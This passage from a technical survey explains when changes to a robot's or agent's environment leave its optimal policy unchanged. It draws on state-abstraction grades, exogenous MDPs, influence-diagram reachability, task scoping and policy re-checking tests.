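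A change in the odds doesn't always change the agent's best action. In an example from Kaelbling and colleagues, one of two doors hides a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the tiger's door is worth −100, opening the other is worth 10, and listening for the tiger is worth −1. Suppose the agent has one action left. At odds of 30:70, opening the safer door is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 100 = −23, so listening is better, as it is at 70:30. The best action changes only when the probability that the tiger is behind a particular door crosses 10% or 90%. The two-door robot is more sensitive to the odds because a wrong guess adds only 6 steps, so it should always guess.

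The tiger problem also shows that a change to the agent's sensors can alter its optimal policy. When listening gives the correct side 85% of the time and the agent has unlimited time, it should listen until it has heard the tiger two more times on one side than on the other. If the reliability falls to 65%, it should wait for a difference of five, even though the tiger, the doors and the rewards are the same. Changes in lighting or background noise could have this effect on a robot. Amazon's covered skylights may be an example.

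### Objects that are also obstacles

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein's first example of a modification is moving a table and removing a rug. Removing the rug doesn't affect the robot's route if the floor underneath is equally easy to cross. Moving the table can change the route, because the robot can't drive through it. Someone who thinks the robot's task involves neither object may expect both changes to be safe.

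If the robot's best route takes 6 moves and the table ends up in the middle of it, the robot may have to take a route of 8, which the user will probably notice. Moving the table can also open up a route, which is easier to overlook. If the table used to block a gap that allows a trip of 4 moves, the robot will now go through the gap. Its performance improves, so a limit on slack can't detect the change, even though the robot could now hit a vase on the other side.

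The designer can discover the damage by examining the actor's new sample trips, but only after using a wrong estimate of the benefit to decide to move the table.

It helps to describe an object by several features, such as a vase's position, weight and fragility. Replacing a porcelain vase with a plastic one of the same shape and weight changes only what happens when the box hits it. Moving the vase may also change which cells the robot can enter, but it doesn't in the box-pushing simulation, since Saisubramanian and Zilberstein count moving the vase as policy-preserving. Knocking the vase over carries a penalty for the side effect but evidently doesn't delay the robot. A stone urn that stopped the box would belong partly to F_P, although the robot's state representation could be the same.

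### Agents that share a road

A modification can also affect an agent's policy through other agents. For groups such as self-driving cars, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein rule this out by assuming that a modification creates no new coordination problem. They add that any effect on coordination will appear as a slack violation.

Filling potholes is policy-preserving in their simulation, where the penalty for driving fast is 1 per cell whether or not there is a pothole. On a real road, other drivers may respond to the repair. Suppose road A takes 10 minutes plus a minute for every 10 other cars on it, and road B always takes 15. Twenty other cars use road A, so a self-driving car that ignores potholes takes it and arrives in 12 minutes. Then the city fills the potholes. Sixty more drivers, who had been making a 25-minute detour to protect their cars, switch to road A. It now takes 18 minutes,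 and the self-driving car should use road B.

The car's model never included the potholes, but it did reflect the traffic, at least through the travel time, and repairing the potholes changed the traffic. In terms of the explicit theorem, the repair alters the task reward through the other drivers' policies.

Checking the slack would not necessarily reveal this, because the slack only limits how much worse the actors may do and doesn't test whether their policies are the same. The car's best trip has gone from 12 minutes to 15, a loss of 25%. In their driving experiments with 10 to 300 actors, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein set the slack to exactly 25% of each actor's optimal cost, so this loss would be within the limit. If a repair drew traffic away from a road instead, the car might change its route and arrive sooner, with no loss to detect.

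Earlier causal models of several agents assumed that a change is visible either to all of them or to none of them before they choose their policies. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) allows any subset of agents to take a change into account. In this example, the human drivers can see the new asphalt and the self-driving car can't, but the car still has to respond to what the drivers do. Checking only what the car observes would miss this, as would checking each agent separately while assuming that the others carry on as before. Saisubramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm doesn't account for such interference when it selects a modification.

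### What to add to "unobserved"

A condition that covers all these cases has to refer to the consequences of the agent's actions as well as to its inputs. Call everything that the agent has observed and done so far its history. For every history, the modification must leave the following unchanged:

- the actions available to the agent
- the probabilities of its next observation and task reward, given each of those actions

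These probabilities must include the effects of any hidden features and of other agents' reactions. If they are the same before and after the modification, every policy that chooses actions based on the history keeps the same expected total reward. The same policies are therefore optimal, and an actor whose tie-breaking rule ignores the modification will choose the same one. The best achievable reward is also unchanged, so the actor needs no slack.

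If a robot plans from a fixed model, the condition must hold in that model for its policy to stay the same. This happens automatically when nobody updates the model. For the robot to also perform as well as before, the condition must hold in the actual room. If a robot updates its model or learns by trial, the condition must hold in the actual room both for its policy to stay the same and for it to perform as well as before. Even then, chance variation in its experience may change its policy.

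The condition is sufficient but not necessary, since a cover with a success probability of 0.7 violates it and the robot still goes over the rug. To rely on the condition, a user has to find out how the box moves on the new cover. Pushing the box across the cover a few dozen times would give a fair estimate, but a list of the robot's sensors would not.

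## What if the agent observes the feature but has no use for it?

A harmless change can also look risky if we judge it by the robot's list of sensors. A robot with a camera may record the colour of every wall it passes and have no reason to act on it. If the box is as easy to push past a red wall as a blue one, and the goal is equally far away, the optimal actions are the same. The explicit theorem covers this case because none of its conditions concerns what the robot observes.

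We can call a feature irrelevant if the set of optimal actions is the same for each of its values, whatever the other features are. An agent that plans correctly, and breaks ties by a rule that ignores the feature, then does the same thing in front of either wall. (A trained neural network might not, since it can pick up a reaction to the colour during training.)

Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, use a weaker condition, *policy irrelevance*. A feature is policy-irrelevant in a state if at least one action is optimal for all of the feature's values, with everything else held fixed. Suppose both ways round a table are optimal when the wall is red, but only the right-hand way is optimal when it is blue. The colour is policy-irrelevant because going right is always optimal. But repainting the wall could still change the route of a robot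 that takes the first optimal action on its list, since it might go left when the wall is red. To keep the route the same, a designer needs the whole set of optimal actions to stay the same, or has to know that the robot chooses the shared one.

A feature can be irrelevant in some states and relevant in others. In Jong and Stone's example, a simulated taxi on a 5 by 5 grid has to collect a passenger and drive to one of four landmarks. They trained a learning agent 25 times, for about 75,000 steps each, and tested whether its action values in each cell were consistent with the same action being best for every destination. While the passenger was waiting in the top left corner, the values were consistent with this in every cell. Once the passenger was on board, they were consistent with it only in four cells at the bottom, where driving north is best for every destination. Changing the destination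 before the pick-up therefore doesn't change the taxi's route to the passenger.

Features can also be irrelevant one at a time but not together. Jong and Stone point out that if we duplicate an important feature, each copy becomes irrelevant given the other. If two lamps both show which of two doors is open, a robot needs only one of them. A user who checks each lamp separately will conclude that neither matters, and may then remove both.

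### Five grades of irrelevance

State abstraction means treating several states as one. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, list five grades of irrelevance for it. The strictest requires the rewards and transition probabilities to be the same for every value of the feature, while the loosest, called policy irrelevance, requires only the best action to be the same. Abel (2020), in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the formal definitions and the ordering, in which each grade implies all the looser ones.

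In an example from Walsh and colleagues, an agent moves around a grid. Its state consists of two coordinates, X and Y, and two numbers, Counter and Color. The agent can spend a turn raising either number. Raising Counter always costs 1, while raising Color costs 1 plus the current value of Color. Three of the four features are irrelevant to different degrees:

- Counter has no effect on rewards or on the other features, so it meets the strictest standard.
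- Color affects the value of one action, raising Color, which the agent has no reason to take. The best action and its value are the same for every Color.
- Y affects how much reward the agent can expect, but the best action depends only on X.

The remaining two grades concern the values of all the actions. Suppose a lamp shows whether a lift will stop at landing A or landing B, and the robot needs 5 more steps from either landing. The lift ride takes 1 step, so taking the lift is worth −6 whatever the lamp shows, and the only alternative, a ramp, is worth −8. The lamp meets the weaker grade because the optimal action values are the same for both signals, even though the robot ends up in different places. The stricter grade requires equal values under every policy that ignores the lamp. The lamp doesn't meet it, because a policy that wanders on landing B does worse when the lift stops there.

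Now someone puts a cabinet on landing B, which adds 4 steps. When the lamp shows B, taking the lift is worth −10, so the robot should use the ramp. The lamp has become relevant to the robot's choice, although nobody changed the lamp. Only the strictest grade rules this out, and only if the new arrangement has the same effect for every value of the feature.

| What is the same for every value of the feature | Same policy if the feature's value changes? | Same policy if the way the feature evolves changes? | Still irrelevant if something else changes? |
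|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the change treats all its values alike |
| Action values under every policy that ignores it | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Optimal action values | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Set of best actions, and their value | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| Set of best actions only | Yes | Not always | Not always |

The third column follows from the same argument as the theorem for the rug. If a state's optimal value doesn't depend on the feature, the probabilities of the feature's next value drop out of the calculation, so a designer can change them without changing the optimal policy. If the optimal value does depend on the feature, changing those probabilities shifts an average used in the calculation, which can change the best action.

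*Minimax PAC Bounds for Learning in Exogenous Contextual MDPs* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2026) includes an example of such a shift in one of its proofs. An agent chooses between two branches and then earns 1 point per step until its run ends. At each step the environment draws a context, 1 or 2, which the agent observes before it acts. On the left branch, context 2 ends the run. On the right branch, context 1 ends it with some probability, which we can set to 1/9. The current context doesn't affect where the branches lead, and the agent's actions have no effect once it has chosen a branch. So observing the context doesn't help in any state.

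The probabilities of the two contexts still affect which branch is best. If context 1 comes up 90% of the time, each branch has a 10% chance per step of ending the run, so the agent can choose either. At 95%, the chance is 5% on the left and 10.6% on the right, so the agent should go left. At 85%, the chances are 15% and 9.4%, so it should go right.

Small shifts of this kind can be hard for an agent to detect. Pla and colleagues prove that the worst-case number of samples needed is at least proportional to β³/ε², where β = 1/(1 − γ) and ε is the loss we will accept. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and an accepted loss of 1 point, β³/ε² is a million. A designer who watches a learning agent for a few thousand steps after such a shift may see no reaction.

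### Why a learning agent may still need the feature

Jong and Stone show that leaving a feature out of the state can lead a learning agent to the wrong policy, even if the feature never affects the best action. Their example amounts to a game with two rounds and two levers. In the first round, the left lever gives no reward and leads to a rich room, while the right lever gives a reward of 1 and leads to a poor room. In the rich room, both levers give 3. In the poor room, the left lever gives 0 and the right one gives 1.

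The agent can get the best total, 3, by pulling left first and right second, without knowing which room it is in. The room is therefore policy-irrelevant. But suppose the engineers merge the two rooms into a single state. The agent then learns one value, v, for that state. Pulling left in the first round appears to be worth 0 + v and pulling right 1 + v, so the agent pulls right and gets a total of 2.

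Walsh and colleagues report that planning with the merged states gives a policy that is optimal in the original problem for every grade except policy irrelevance. Q-learning, a standard method that updates action values from experience, also finds an optimal policy for the three strictest grades. If the merged states share only their best action and its value, Q-learning's estimates may never settle unless the agent's behaviour during learning is fixed, but the policy they imply is still optimal. Under policy irrelevance, the estimates can settle on values that imply a suboptimal policy.

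Abel's table gives policy irrelevance a value loss of zero, which seems to contradict a theorem a few lines later that policy irrelevance does not always preserve the optimal policy. Both are true if the table refers to the best policy that ignores the feature and the theorem refers to the policy that the agent finds by planning with merged states. In the lever game, "left, then right" loses no value, but a planner that can't distinguish the rooms won't find it. Walsh and colleagues note that methods that search among policies directly may still work. Jong and Stone's remedy is to let the agent ignore the feature only within temporary sub-policies, which it can learn to avoid where they do harm.

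A designer who sees a feature in an agent's state has weak evidence that changing its value will alter the policy, because the agent's engineers can have a good reason to keep a feature that never affects the best action.

### Features that the agent cannot influence

The context in Pla and colleagues' example is exogenous, since the agent's actions have no effect on it. It is easy to assume that such features are irrelevant, but often they aren't. Dietterich and colleagues divide the state into an exogenous part x and the rest, e, and require that

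P(e′, x′ | e, x, a) = P(x′ | x) · P(e′ | e, x, a)

The next x depends only on the present x, while the next e may depend on everything, including x. This is nearly the reverse of the dirt on the rug, which the robot affects but which doesn't affect the robot's movements.

Dietterich and colleagues also assume that the reward is a sum of two parts, r_exo(x) + r_end(e, x, a). Their Theorem 1 states that the optimal value with h steps left then splits in the same way:

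V(e, x; h) = V_exo(x; h) + V_end(e, x; h)

The proof is by induction on the number of steps. With one step left, r_exo(x) is the same for every action, so we can take it outside the maximization. With h steps left, suppose that the split holds for h − 1. The expected value of V_exo(x′; h − 1) depends only on P(x′ | x), which no action changes, so we can take this term outside as well. What remains inside is

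V_end(e, x; h) = max over a of { r_end(e, x, a) + γ · E[V_end(e′, x′; h − 1)] }

with r_end standing for its average if the reward is random. Lemma 1 follows directly. Since V_exo is the same under every policy, any policy that is optimal for the remaining problem is also optimal for the original one.

The theorem removes part of the reward but leaves the exogenous feature x in the remaining problem, where it still appears in the reward, the transitions to e′ and the future value. Dietterich and colleagues' main application is a mobile phone network, where the reward is minus the number of users with low bandwidth. Customer demand rises and falls with news, special events and traffic accidents, which the network does not control, but the best settings can still depend on demand.

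For example, suppose a tower can either keep everyone on one channel, which gives every user beyond the hundredth a slow connection, or spread users over two channels, which always gives 10 users a slow connection. With 80 users, one channel is better because nobody has a slow connection, compared with 10 people on two channels. With 150 users, two channels are better because only 10 people have a slow connection, compared with 50 on one channel. If a storm slows down another 20 users whatever the tower does, those 20 belong to r_exo. Protecting them from the storm would raise the reward without changing the policy. Moving a concert into the area could change the policy by adding users, even though the tower has no influence over concerts.

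*Reinforcement Learning with Exogenous States and Rewards* (2023), a later treatment of the same decomposition, adds that the state has a unique largest exogenous part, but that a portion of this part may not be exogenous by itself. For example, if tomorrow's demand depends on today's news, demand and the news are exogenous together. If we count the news as part of e, demand no longer meets the definition, because tomorrow's demand depends on more than today's demand.

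### A stricter meaning of "exogenous"

*Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Exogenous Information* uses "exogenous" more narrowly. The exogenous part still evolves independently of the agent but, like the ducks on the pond, it also has no effect on the controllable part or the reward. Exogenous features in this sense are therefore always irrelevant.

| Model | Can the agent influence the feature? | Can the feature influence the rest of the state? | Can the feature affect the task reward? | Is it always irrelevant? |
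|---|---|---|---|---|
| The theorem for the rug | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Dietterich and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* | No | No | No | Yes |

The two meanings are easy to confuse. *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) states that both earlier approaches filter out the exogenous process and therefore give suboptimal policies. This description doesn't fit Theorem 1, which keeps x in the remaining problem. In the narrower model, an agent can ignore the exogenous part and still act optimally.

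Liang and colleagues study problems in which the exogenous part matters a great deal, such as deciding how much stock to order. Tomorrow's stock is today's stock plus the order minus demand, or zero if demand exceeds today's stock plus the order. Pla and colleagues treat the next piece in Tetris as an exogenous context and note that a policy that ignores it would be suboptimal. The mix of future pieces also matters, because a player who leaves a column open for long straight pieces should stop if the game no longer supplies them.

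Recent work also bears on how soon an agent will react to a change in an exogenous feature. *Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Exogenous Dynamics* (Maran, Salaorni and Restelli, 2026) discusses an operator who releases water from a reservoir and sees each day's inflow regardless of how much is released. An agent that sees the inflow this way and already knows how its actions affect the water level can learn about the inflow without trying actions that look inferior. Maran and colleagues measure learning by regret, the total reward lost compared with an optimal policy. Over K episodes of H steps, the main term of their regret bound is H²√(S•K), where S• is the number of exogenous states. For a standard algorithm, it is H²√(S•S◇AK), where S◇ is the number of controllable states and A is the number of actions. With 100 controllable states and 5 actions, their main term is smaller by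 a factor of √500, or about 22, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The robot stopped crossing the rug, so it never found out that the slippery cover had gone. The reservoir agent, by contrast, will get data on both changes if the rainfall pattern changes and later changes back, whatever policy it follows. But this depends on the agent already knowing its rewards and how the controllable part works. Liang and colleagues prove that without this knowledge, an agent that always takes the action that currently looks best can keep losing reward at a constant rate.

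### Causes of the reward, and causes of those causes

An observed feature can matter to the agent's choices even if it doesn't appear in the reward. In CartPole, a standard test in which an agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced on it, the reward depends only on the cart's position and the pole's angle. But if the pole is upright, the best push depends on which way it is swinging. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, 2020) uses this example to show that predicting the total future reward also requires the velocities of the cart and the pole.

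Their general rule is to keep all the *causal ancestors* of the reward. We begin with the features the reward depends on, then add any feature that influences the next value of a feature already on the list, and repeat until there is nothing left to add. For a robot in a room, the list might begin with its position. Friction influences the robot's next position, and a leaking pipe influences friction, so we add both. The wallpaper influences none of these, so we leave it out.

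Zhang and colleagues prove that the ancestors are sufficient in the strictest of the five senses. States that agree on all the ancestors have the same rewards and the same probabilities of leading to each group of states that agree in this way. The proof assumes that features affect one another only from one time step to the next, and that the environments differ by an intervention on a single observed feature. They study block Markov decision processes, in which a hidden state produces what the agent observes and each observation corresponds to only one hidden state. Changing the wallpaper or moving a camera is harmless as long as the agent can still work out the hidden state. Dimming the lights until two positions look identical would break the assumption that each observation corresponds to only one hidden state.

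The dirt on the rug isn't an ancestor either, although the robot causes it. If the dirt began to clog the wheels, it would become an ancestor.

The list of ancestors can include features that don't affect the optimal policy. Color in Walsh and colleagues' grid is an ancestor of the reward because it determines how much an action subtracts from it, but the agent never needs that action. The number of users the storm slows down is part of the reward itself, but it doesn't change the best settings. A designer who leaves all the ancestors alone will therefore reject some safe changes.

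The list can also be too short if the agent can't observe one of the ancestors. Suppose a robot can't detect water on the floor but can recognize a wet-floor sign. The sign doesn't make the floor slippery and plays no part in the reward, so it isn't an ancestor. But the robot should take a longer route when it sees the sign, because the sign is evidence of water, which does affect its movements. If a cleaner removes the sign and leaves the water, the robot will take the short route and slip.

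## How can one check in advance that a change is safe?

To check a change in advance, a designer has to know details of the agent's model that may be impossible to find out. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe their scheme as a game with incomplete information, because the designer doesn't know the agent's model and learns how a modification affects the policy only after the agent has planned again.

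The designer can edit the map it shares with the actor, let the actor plan on the edited map, and move the furniture only if the new sample trips match the old ones. But the trips don't show what the actor would do in cells it doesn't visit. The actor also has to plan again for every candidate change, which takes a lot of computing time if the model is large. Saisubramanian and colleagues add that it is hard to generalize from one tested modification to another without knowing the actor's model.

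Four tests can replace such trials or narrow down what to try. To use a causal diagram, the designer needs to know only what influences what. Task scoping needs the rules for every action. Re-checking the old policy needs all the rewards and probabilities of the changed room. A margin test can work with limits on how much the rewards and probabilities have changed, but it also needs the gap in value between the agent's best action and the next best.

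### Tracing influences in a diagram

An influence diagram represents a decision problem as a network. Chance nodes stand for features that the agent doesn't choose, decision nodes for its choices, and utility nodes for the quantities it tries to maximize. An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node's value depends on the node where the arrow starts. An arrow into a decision node means that the agent observes the node where the arrow starts before choosing.

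Koller and Milch (2001), in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, extended these diagrams to several agents and devised a test for whether the rule behind one decision can affect which rule is best for another. Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, generalized the test to ordinary features, such as a cover on a rug. They call the property that it detects *r-reachability*. The test has three steps:

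1. Add an extra node with an arrow into the feature. It stands for whatever sets the feature's probabilities, such as the user's choice of floor covering.
2. Treat the decision as known, along with everything that the agent observes before making it.
3. Look for an open path from the extra node to one of the agent's utilities that the decision can influence. If there is one, the feature is r-reachable.

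A path may follow arrows in either direction. Under the rule of d-separation, it is open if no node along the way blocks it. A node where two arrows meet head to head blocks the path unless that node, or something downstream of it, is known. Any other node along the way blocks the path only if it is known.

Suppose the robot makes a single decision, whether to go over the rug or around it, and its only utility is a short trip time. The route influences the trip time, and the route and the cover together determine how dirty the rug gets. The only path from the extra node to the trip time is

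user → cover → dirt ← route → trip time

Two arrows meet at the dirt, which the robot doesn't know in advance, so the path is closed there. It is also closed at the route, which is known. The cover is therefore not reachable, so laying it can't change the best route.

If the cover is slippery, the diagram needs another arrow, from the cover to the trip time. This creates the path user → cover → trip time. The robot doesn't observe the cover, so the path is open and the cover is reachable.

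The test also detects the problem with the wet-floor sign, which isn't a causal ancestor of the reward. Here the path is

cleaner → sign ← water → trip time

The robot sees the sign before it chooses a route, so the node where the two arrows meet is known and the path is open. A change in the cleaner's habits can therefore alter the best route. For example, if the cleaner starts leaving the sign out all week, the sign is no longer evidence of water, and the robot should stop taking the detour.

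Taken literally, the definition of d-separation in Hammond and colleagues' 2021 paper gives the wrong answer here. Under that definition, a node where two arrows meet is closed unless the node and everything downstream of it are known, and the trip time, which is downstream of the sign, isn't known in advance. Their 2023 paper on causality in games gives the standard rule.

### What the diagram can and cannot establish

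The test is sound, which means that if a feature isn't reachable, changing its probabilities can't alter which rules are optimal. This holds for any probabilities and utilities that fit the arrows, so the designer doesn't need to know them. The test is also complete, which means that if a feature is reachable, changing its probabilities can alter which rules are optimal for at least some probabilities and utilities that fit the same arrows.

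Koller and Milch point out that a node can be reachable and still not matter, given the actual numbers. For example, a moderately slippery cover is reachable even though the robot should still go over the rug. No test that uses only the arrows can do better, because the arrows are the same when the cover is so slippery that the robot should go around.

The test is fast. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) note in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* that its computing time grows only in proportion to the number of nodes and arrows. The test's main weakness is that it depends on the designer drawing the right arrows. A user who thinks of the cover as a protective sheet may leave out the arrow to the trip time, and the test will then wrongly classify the cover as safe. A modification can also create a new influence, so the diagram should include every arrow that exists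 either before or after the change.

Reachability concerns the agent's rule, which can stay the same even when the agent's actions change. In an example from Koller and Milch, Alice considers poisoning her neighbour Bob's tree because it blocks her view of the sea. Bob can't tell whether she has poisoned it, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick and call a tree doctor. If Alice gives up poisoning trees, Bob's best rule for when to call stays the same because he can see the tree's condition, but he will presumably call less often.

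A robot that can see a slippery cover is in the same position as Bob. Its rule might be "go around if there is a cover, otherwise go over". Because the robot observes the cover, the path from the user to the trip time is closed, and the rule stays optimal. But the robot will take a different route when the cover is there. To find out whether its actions can change, the designer should start from the cover itself and treat only the decision and the robot's *other* observations as known. The path from the cover to the trip time is then open, so the actions can change.

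The 2023 paper by Hammond and colleagues adds a condition for agents whose rules only have to be best on average. The change must not make possible an observation that never occurred before. In the paper's example, a worker knows whether they are hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. If every worker is hard-working, a rule can be optimal even if it prescribes a terrible choice for lazy ones, because nobody ever follows that part. Once some workers are lazy, the rule is no longer optimal. The same problem can affect a robot that has planned only for the cells it expects to visit. Planning for every state, as value iteration does, avoids it.

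For a robot that decides again at every step, the designer has to draw a copy of the diagram for each step, which can cause false alarms. Suppose the robot's camera will record the colour of a wall after its first move. For the first decision, the diagram contains the open path painter → colour → second move → trip time, so the colour counts as reachable even though the robot has no use for it. Hammond and colleagues note that we can often delete arrows carrying information the robot can ignore before solving the problem. Deleting the arrow from the colour to the second move removes this path.

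*The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (Benthall and Lujan, 2026) defines a related kind of diagram that repeats from one period to the next and has its own discount variable. It resembles a robot's task more closely than a diagram with a fixed number of decisions does.

### Removing what the task does not need

Task scoping works backwards from a goal to find the features that can affect a plan. Kumar, Fishman and colleagues developed it in *Task Scoping* (2020) to speed up planning for agents whose models cover many possible tasks. In the video game Minecraft, an agent that knows how to cook, fight and build shelter doesn't need most of that knowledge to make a bed.

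The method requires a starting state, a goal, and a description of every action that gives the conditions under which it is possible and its effects. The algorithm then builds a list of relevant features:

1. Begin with the features in the goal that don't yet have the right value.
2. Find all the actions that affect a feature on the list. Merge those that have the same effects on the listed features, and record their side effects on other features.
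3. Examine the conditions for these actions. If a condition already holds at the start and none of the actions can disturb it, leave its features off the list. Otherwise, add them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there is nothing to add.

Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated playroom. An agent moves an eye, a hand and a marker around a grid that contains a thermostat, a light switch, a green button, a red button, a ball, a bell and a monkey. The green button turns music on, but only when the lights are on, and the red button turns it off. Once the music is on, the agent can frighten the monkey by throwing the ball at the bell, whether or not the lights are on.

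Suppose the music is already on and the goal is to frighten the monkey. The algorithm finds the action of throwing the ball, which requires the eye and hand to be at the ball, the marker to be at the bell, and the music to be on. The eye, hand and marker aren't in place yet, so the algorithm adds their positions to the list. It doesn't add the music, because the music is already on and throwing the ball doesn't turn it off.

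In the next round, the algorithm finds the actions that move the eye, the hand and the marker. Moving the hand north has two versions. If the thermostat is in the way, the hand flicks it and the temperature changes. Otherwise only the hand moves. Both have the same effect on the hand, so the algorithm merges them into one action that is always possible, with the temperature as a side effect. No action on the way to the goal requires a particular temperature, and none of the movements affects the music, so the algorithm stops.

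| Feature | Kumar and colleagues' term | Meaning | Can the designer change it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Trivially irrelevant | Irrelevant from every starting state | Yes |
| Lights | Causally masked | Makes no difference as long as the music stays on | Yes, if the music stays on |
| Music | Causally linked | Keeps its starting value in every optimal plan, but changing it can make the task more costly | No |
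| Positions of the eye, hand and marker | Relevant | The agent has to change them to reach the goal | Not safely |

The lights and the music are both *conditionally irrelevant*, which means that a planner can ignore them from this starting state but perhaps not from another. The planner can ignore the music because nothing will change it, so the designer must not change it either. If someone turns the music off, the agent has to press the green button first, and if the lights are off too, it has to start with the light switch.

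Task scoping also covers only one starting state. With the music on, turning off the lights doesn't affect the plan, but it does affect what the agent should do in states where the music is off. So for conditionally irrelevant features, task scoping can show that a change is route-preserving, but not that the best actions stay the same in every state.

Kumar and colleagues prove that every plan for the reduced problem also works in the original one, and that the reduced problem keeps at least one of the original's optimal plans. If an agent plans on the reduced problem with a fixed tie-breaking rule, it will find the same plan after an irrelevant feature changes. It may still break ties differently if it plans on the full problem.

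They tested the method on three Minecraft tasks. The times below are in seconds, and the last column includes the scoping itself.

| Task | Planning without scoping | Scoping and planning |
|---|---|---|
| Dye three blocks of wool blue | 168 | 5.14 |
| Make wooden planks | 16.0 | 8.18 |
| Make a blue bed and put it in place | 3,450 | 212 |

Scoping reduced the number of possible states from about 10¹³⁵ to between 10²⁵ and 10²⁸. It took less than 5 seconds in each case because it never searches through the states. On two easier problems, scoping took more time than it saved. In one of these, a delivery problem, the total time rose from 10.6 to 13.4 seconds.

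These times show that irrelevant features can be numerous and easy to find once someone has written down a complete model, but they leave open whether a designer could write such a model for a real house. The method also assumes that the outcome of every action is certain, which excludes the box-pushing robot with its 10% chance of sliding. An earlier short paper sketched the idea for Markov decision processes, but without guarantees or experiments.

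The algorithm merges actions that have the same effects, so it can also overlook a difference in cost. Suppose that a robot can move one cell forward either quickly across a bare floor or slowly across a cover. The algorithm merges the two moves into one action whose conditions don't mention the cover. The proof that an optimal plan survives relies on pairing plans with the same number of steps, which is enough only if the merged actions cost the same. To use the method for choosing floor coverings, a designer should keep actions with different costs separate. The absence of a cover then appears as a condition for the quick move, so the algorithm no longer treats the cover as trivially irrelevant.

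### Re-checking the old policy

If the designer has the old policy and a full model of the changed room, there is an exact test that doesn't require planning from scratch. Let R′ and T′ be the new rewards and transition probabilities. The designer first uses them to calculate V(s), the value of each state under the old policy π. For the box-pushing robot, this means solving 450 linear equations, one for each state. The next step is to calculate the value of taking some other action a once and following the old policy afterwards:

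Q(s, a) = R′(s, a) + γ Σ T′(s, a, s′) · V(s′)

If Q(s, a) is no greater than V(s) for every action in every state, the old policy is still optimal.

Checking single changes of action is enough, even though a better policy might differ from π in many places. Suppose no single change helps. Then a policy that departs from π for two steps and then returns to it can't do better than π either. Its second departure gains nothing, so we can replace that step with π's action without lowering the expected return, which leaves a policy that departs from π only once. The same argument works for any number of steps, and discounting makes the rewards after a very large number of steps negligible.

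Policy iteration, a standard planning method, uses the same check to determine when to stop. If the check fails, the change isn't policy-preserving, and the designer can see at least one state where the old action is no longer best.

The check has to cover every state, even if the designer cares only about the robot's usual trip. Suppose the route over a rug takes 4 moves and the detour around it takes 7. Each move takes one unit of time and never fails, and there is no discount. From the first cell of the detour, the robot should turn back, since this takes 1 + 4 = 5 moves and carrying on takes 6. From the second cell, it should carry on, since this takes 5 moves and turning back takes 6.

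Now the user lays a cover on which every move takes two units of time. The route over the rug takes 8 units, so the robot should take the detour, which takes 7.

| Robot's position | Old action | Time under the old policy | Time if the robot does something else once | Does the old action pass? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Go over the rug | 8 | 1 + 9 = 10 | Yes |
| First cell of the detour | Turn back | 1 + 8 = 9 | 1 + 5 = 6 | No |
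| Second cell of the detour | Carry on | 5 | 1 + 9 = 10 | Yes |

The old policy passes the check at the start, even though it is no longer the best policy from there, because stepping onto the detour doesn't help if the robot then turns back. It fails only in the first cell of the detour, which the robot never enters on its usual trip. A designer who checked only the cells on that trip would wrongly conclude that the robot will still go over the rug.

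The check also assumes that the agent can distinguish the states. Fox and colleagues describe a coin game in which Alice wins if her coin and Bob's show the same side. Bob submits his move in advance and has to confirm it on the day, but by then he has forgotten what he submitted. He loses automatically if his two choices don't match. Suppose Alice always plays heads and Bob chooses heads both times, so he loses. If he changed only one choice, the two would disagree and he would still lose, so checking one decision at a time finds no improvement, even though he would win by changing both.

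If Bob could remember his first choice, "I submitted tails" would be a separate state, and the check would fail there because confirming tails is better than choosing heads. A robot that can't tell two corridors apart has to use the same action in both, so it can have the same problem as Bob. For such a robot, the designer has to compare whole policies.

Passing the check shows that the old policy is still optimal, but not that the agent will choose it. If another action is equally good in some state, the choice depends on the agent's tie-breaking rule. If the old policy's action is strictly better than every alternative in every state, the old policy is the only optimal one, and an agent that plans correctly will choose it.

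### Measuring the margin

Often a designer can't predict a change's exact effect but can put a limit on it. For example, a user may know that a thin mat slows the robot by at most 1%. The policy then remains optimal if the gap in value between the best and second-best actions is large enough in every state.

Suppose the change moves each reward by at most ε and leaves the transition probabilities alone. The total reward of any policy then moves by at most

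ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε / (1 − γ)

The same limit applies to the optimal value of every action. In the worst case, the best action loses this much and the second best gains this much. The old policy therefore stays optimal if the gap in every state exceeds

2ε / (1 − γ)

With ε = 0.01, the gap must exceed 0.2 when γ = 0.9 and 2 when γ = 0.99, because small changes have more time to add up when γ is larger.

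This worst case can occur if two doors lead to separate wings, the robot never leaves the wing it enters, and the change lowers every reward in one wing and raises every reward in the other. More often, the two routes soon meet again, and whatever happens after that affects both equally. Lowering every reward by 0.01 in a task that never ends doesn't change any gap. So the optimal policy may stay the same even when a gap is below the limit.

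For a task without a discount factor, we can replace 1/(1 − γ) with the length of a trip. If no trip takes more than 30 steps on average, whatever the first move and under either the old or the new best policy, the gap must exceed 2 × 0.01 × 30 = 0.6. For a robot that never slips and loses 1 point per move, the gaps are whole numbers, so every cell with a single best move has a gap of at least 1 and the change is safe there. On an open floor, however, many cells have two equally good moves, and even a tiny change can make one better than the other.

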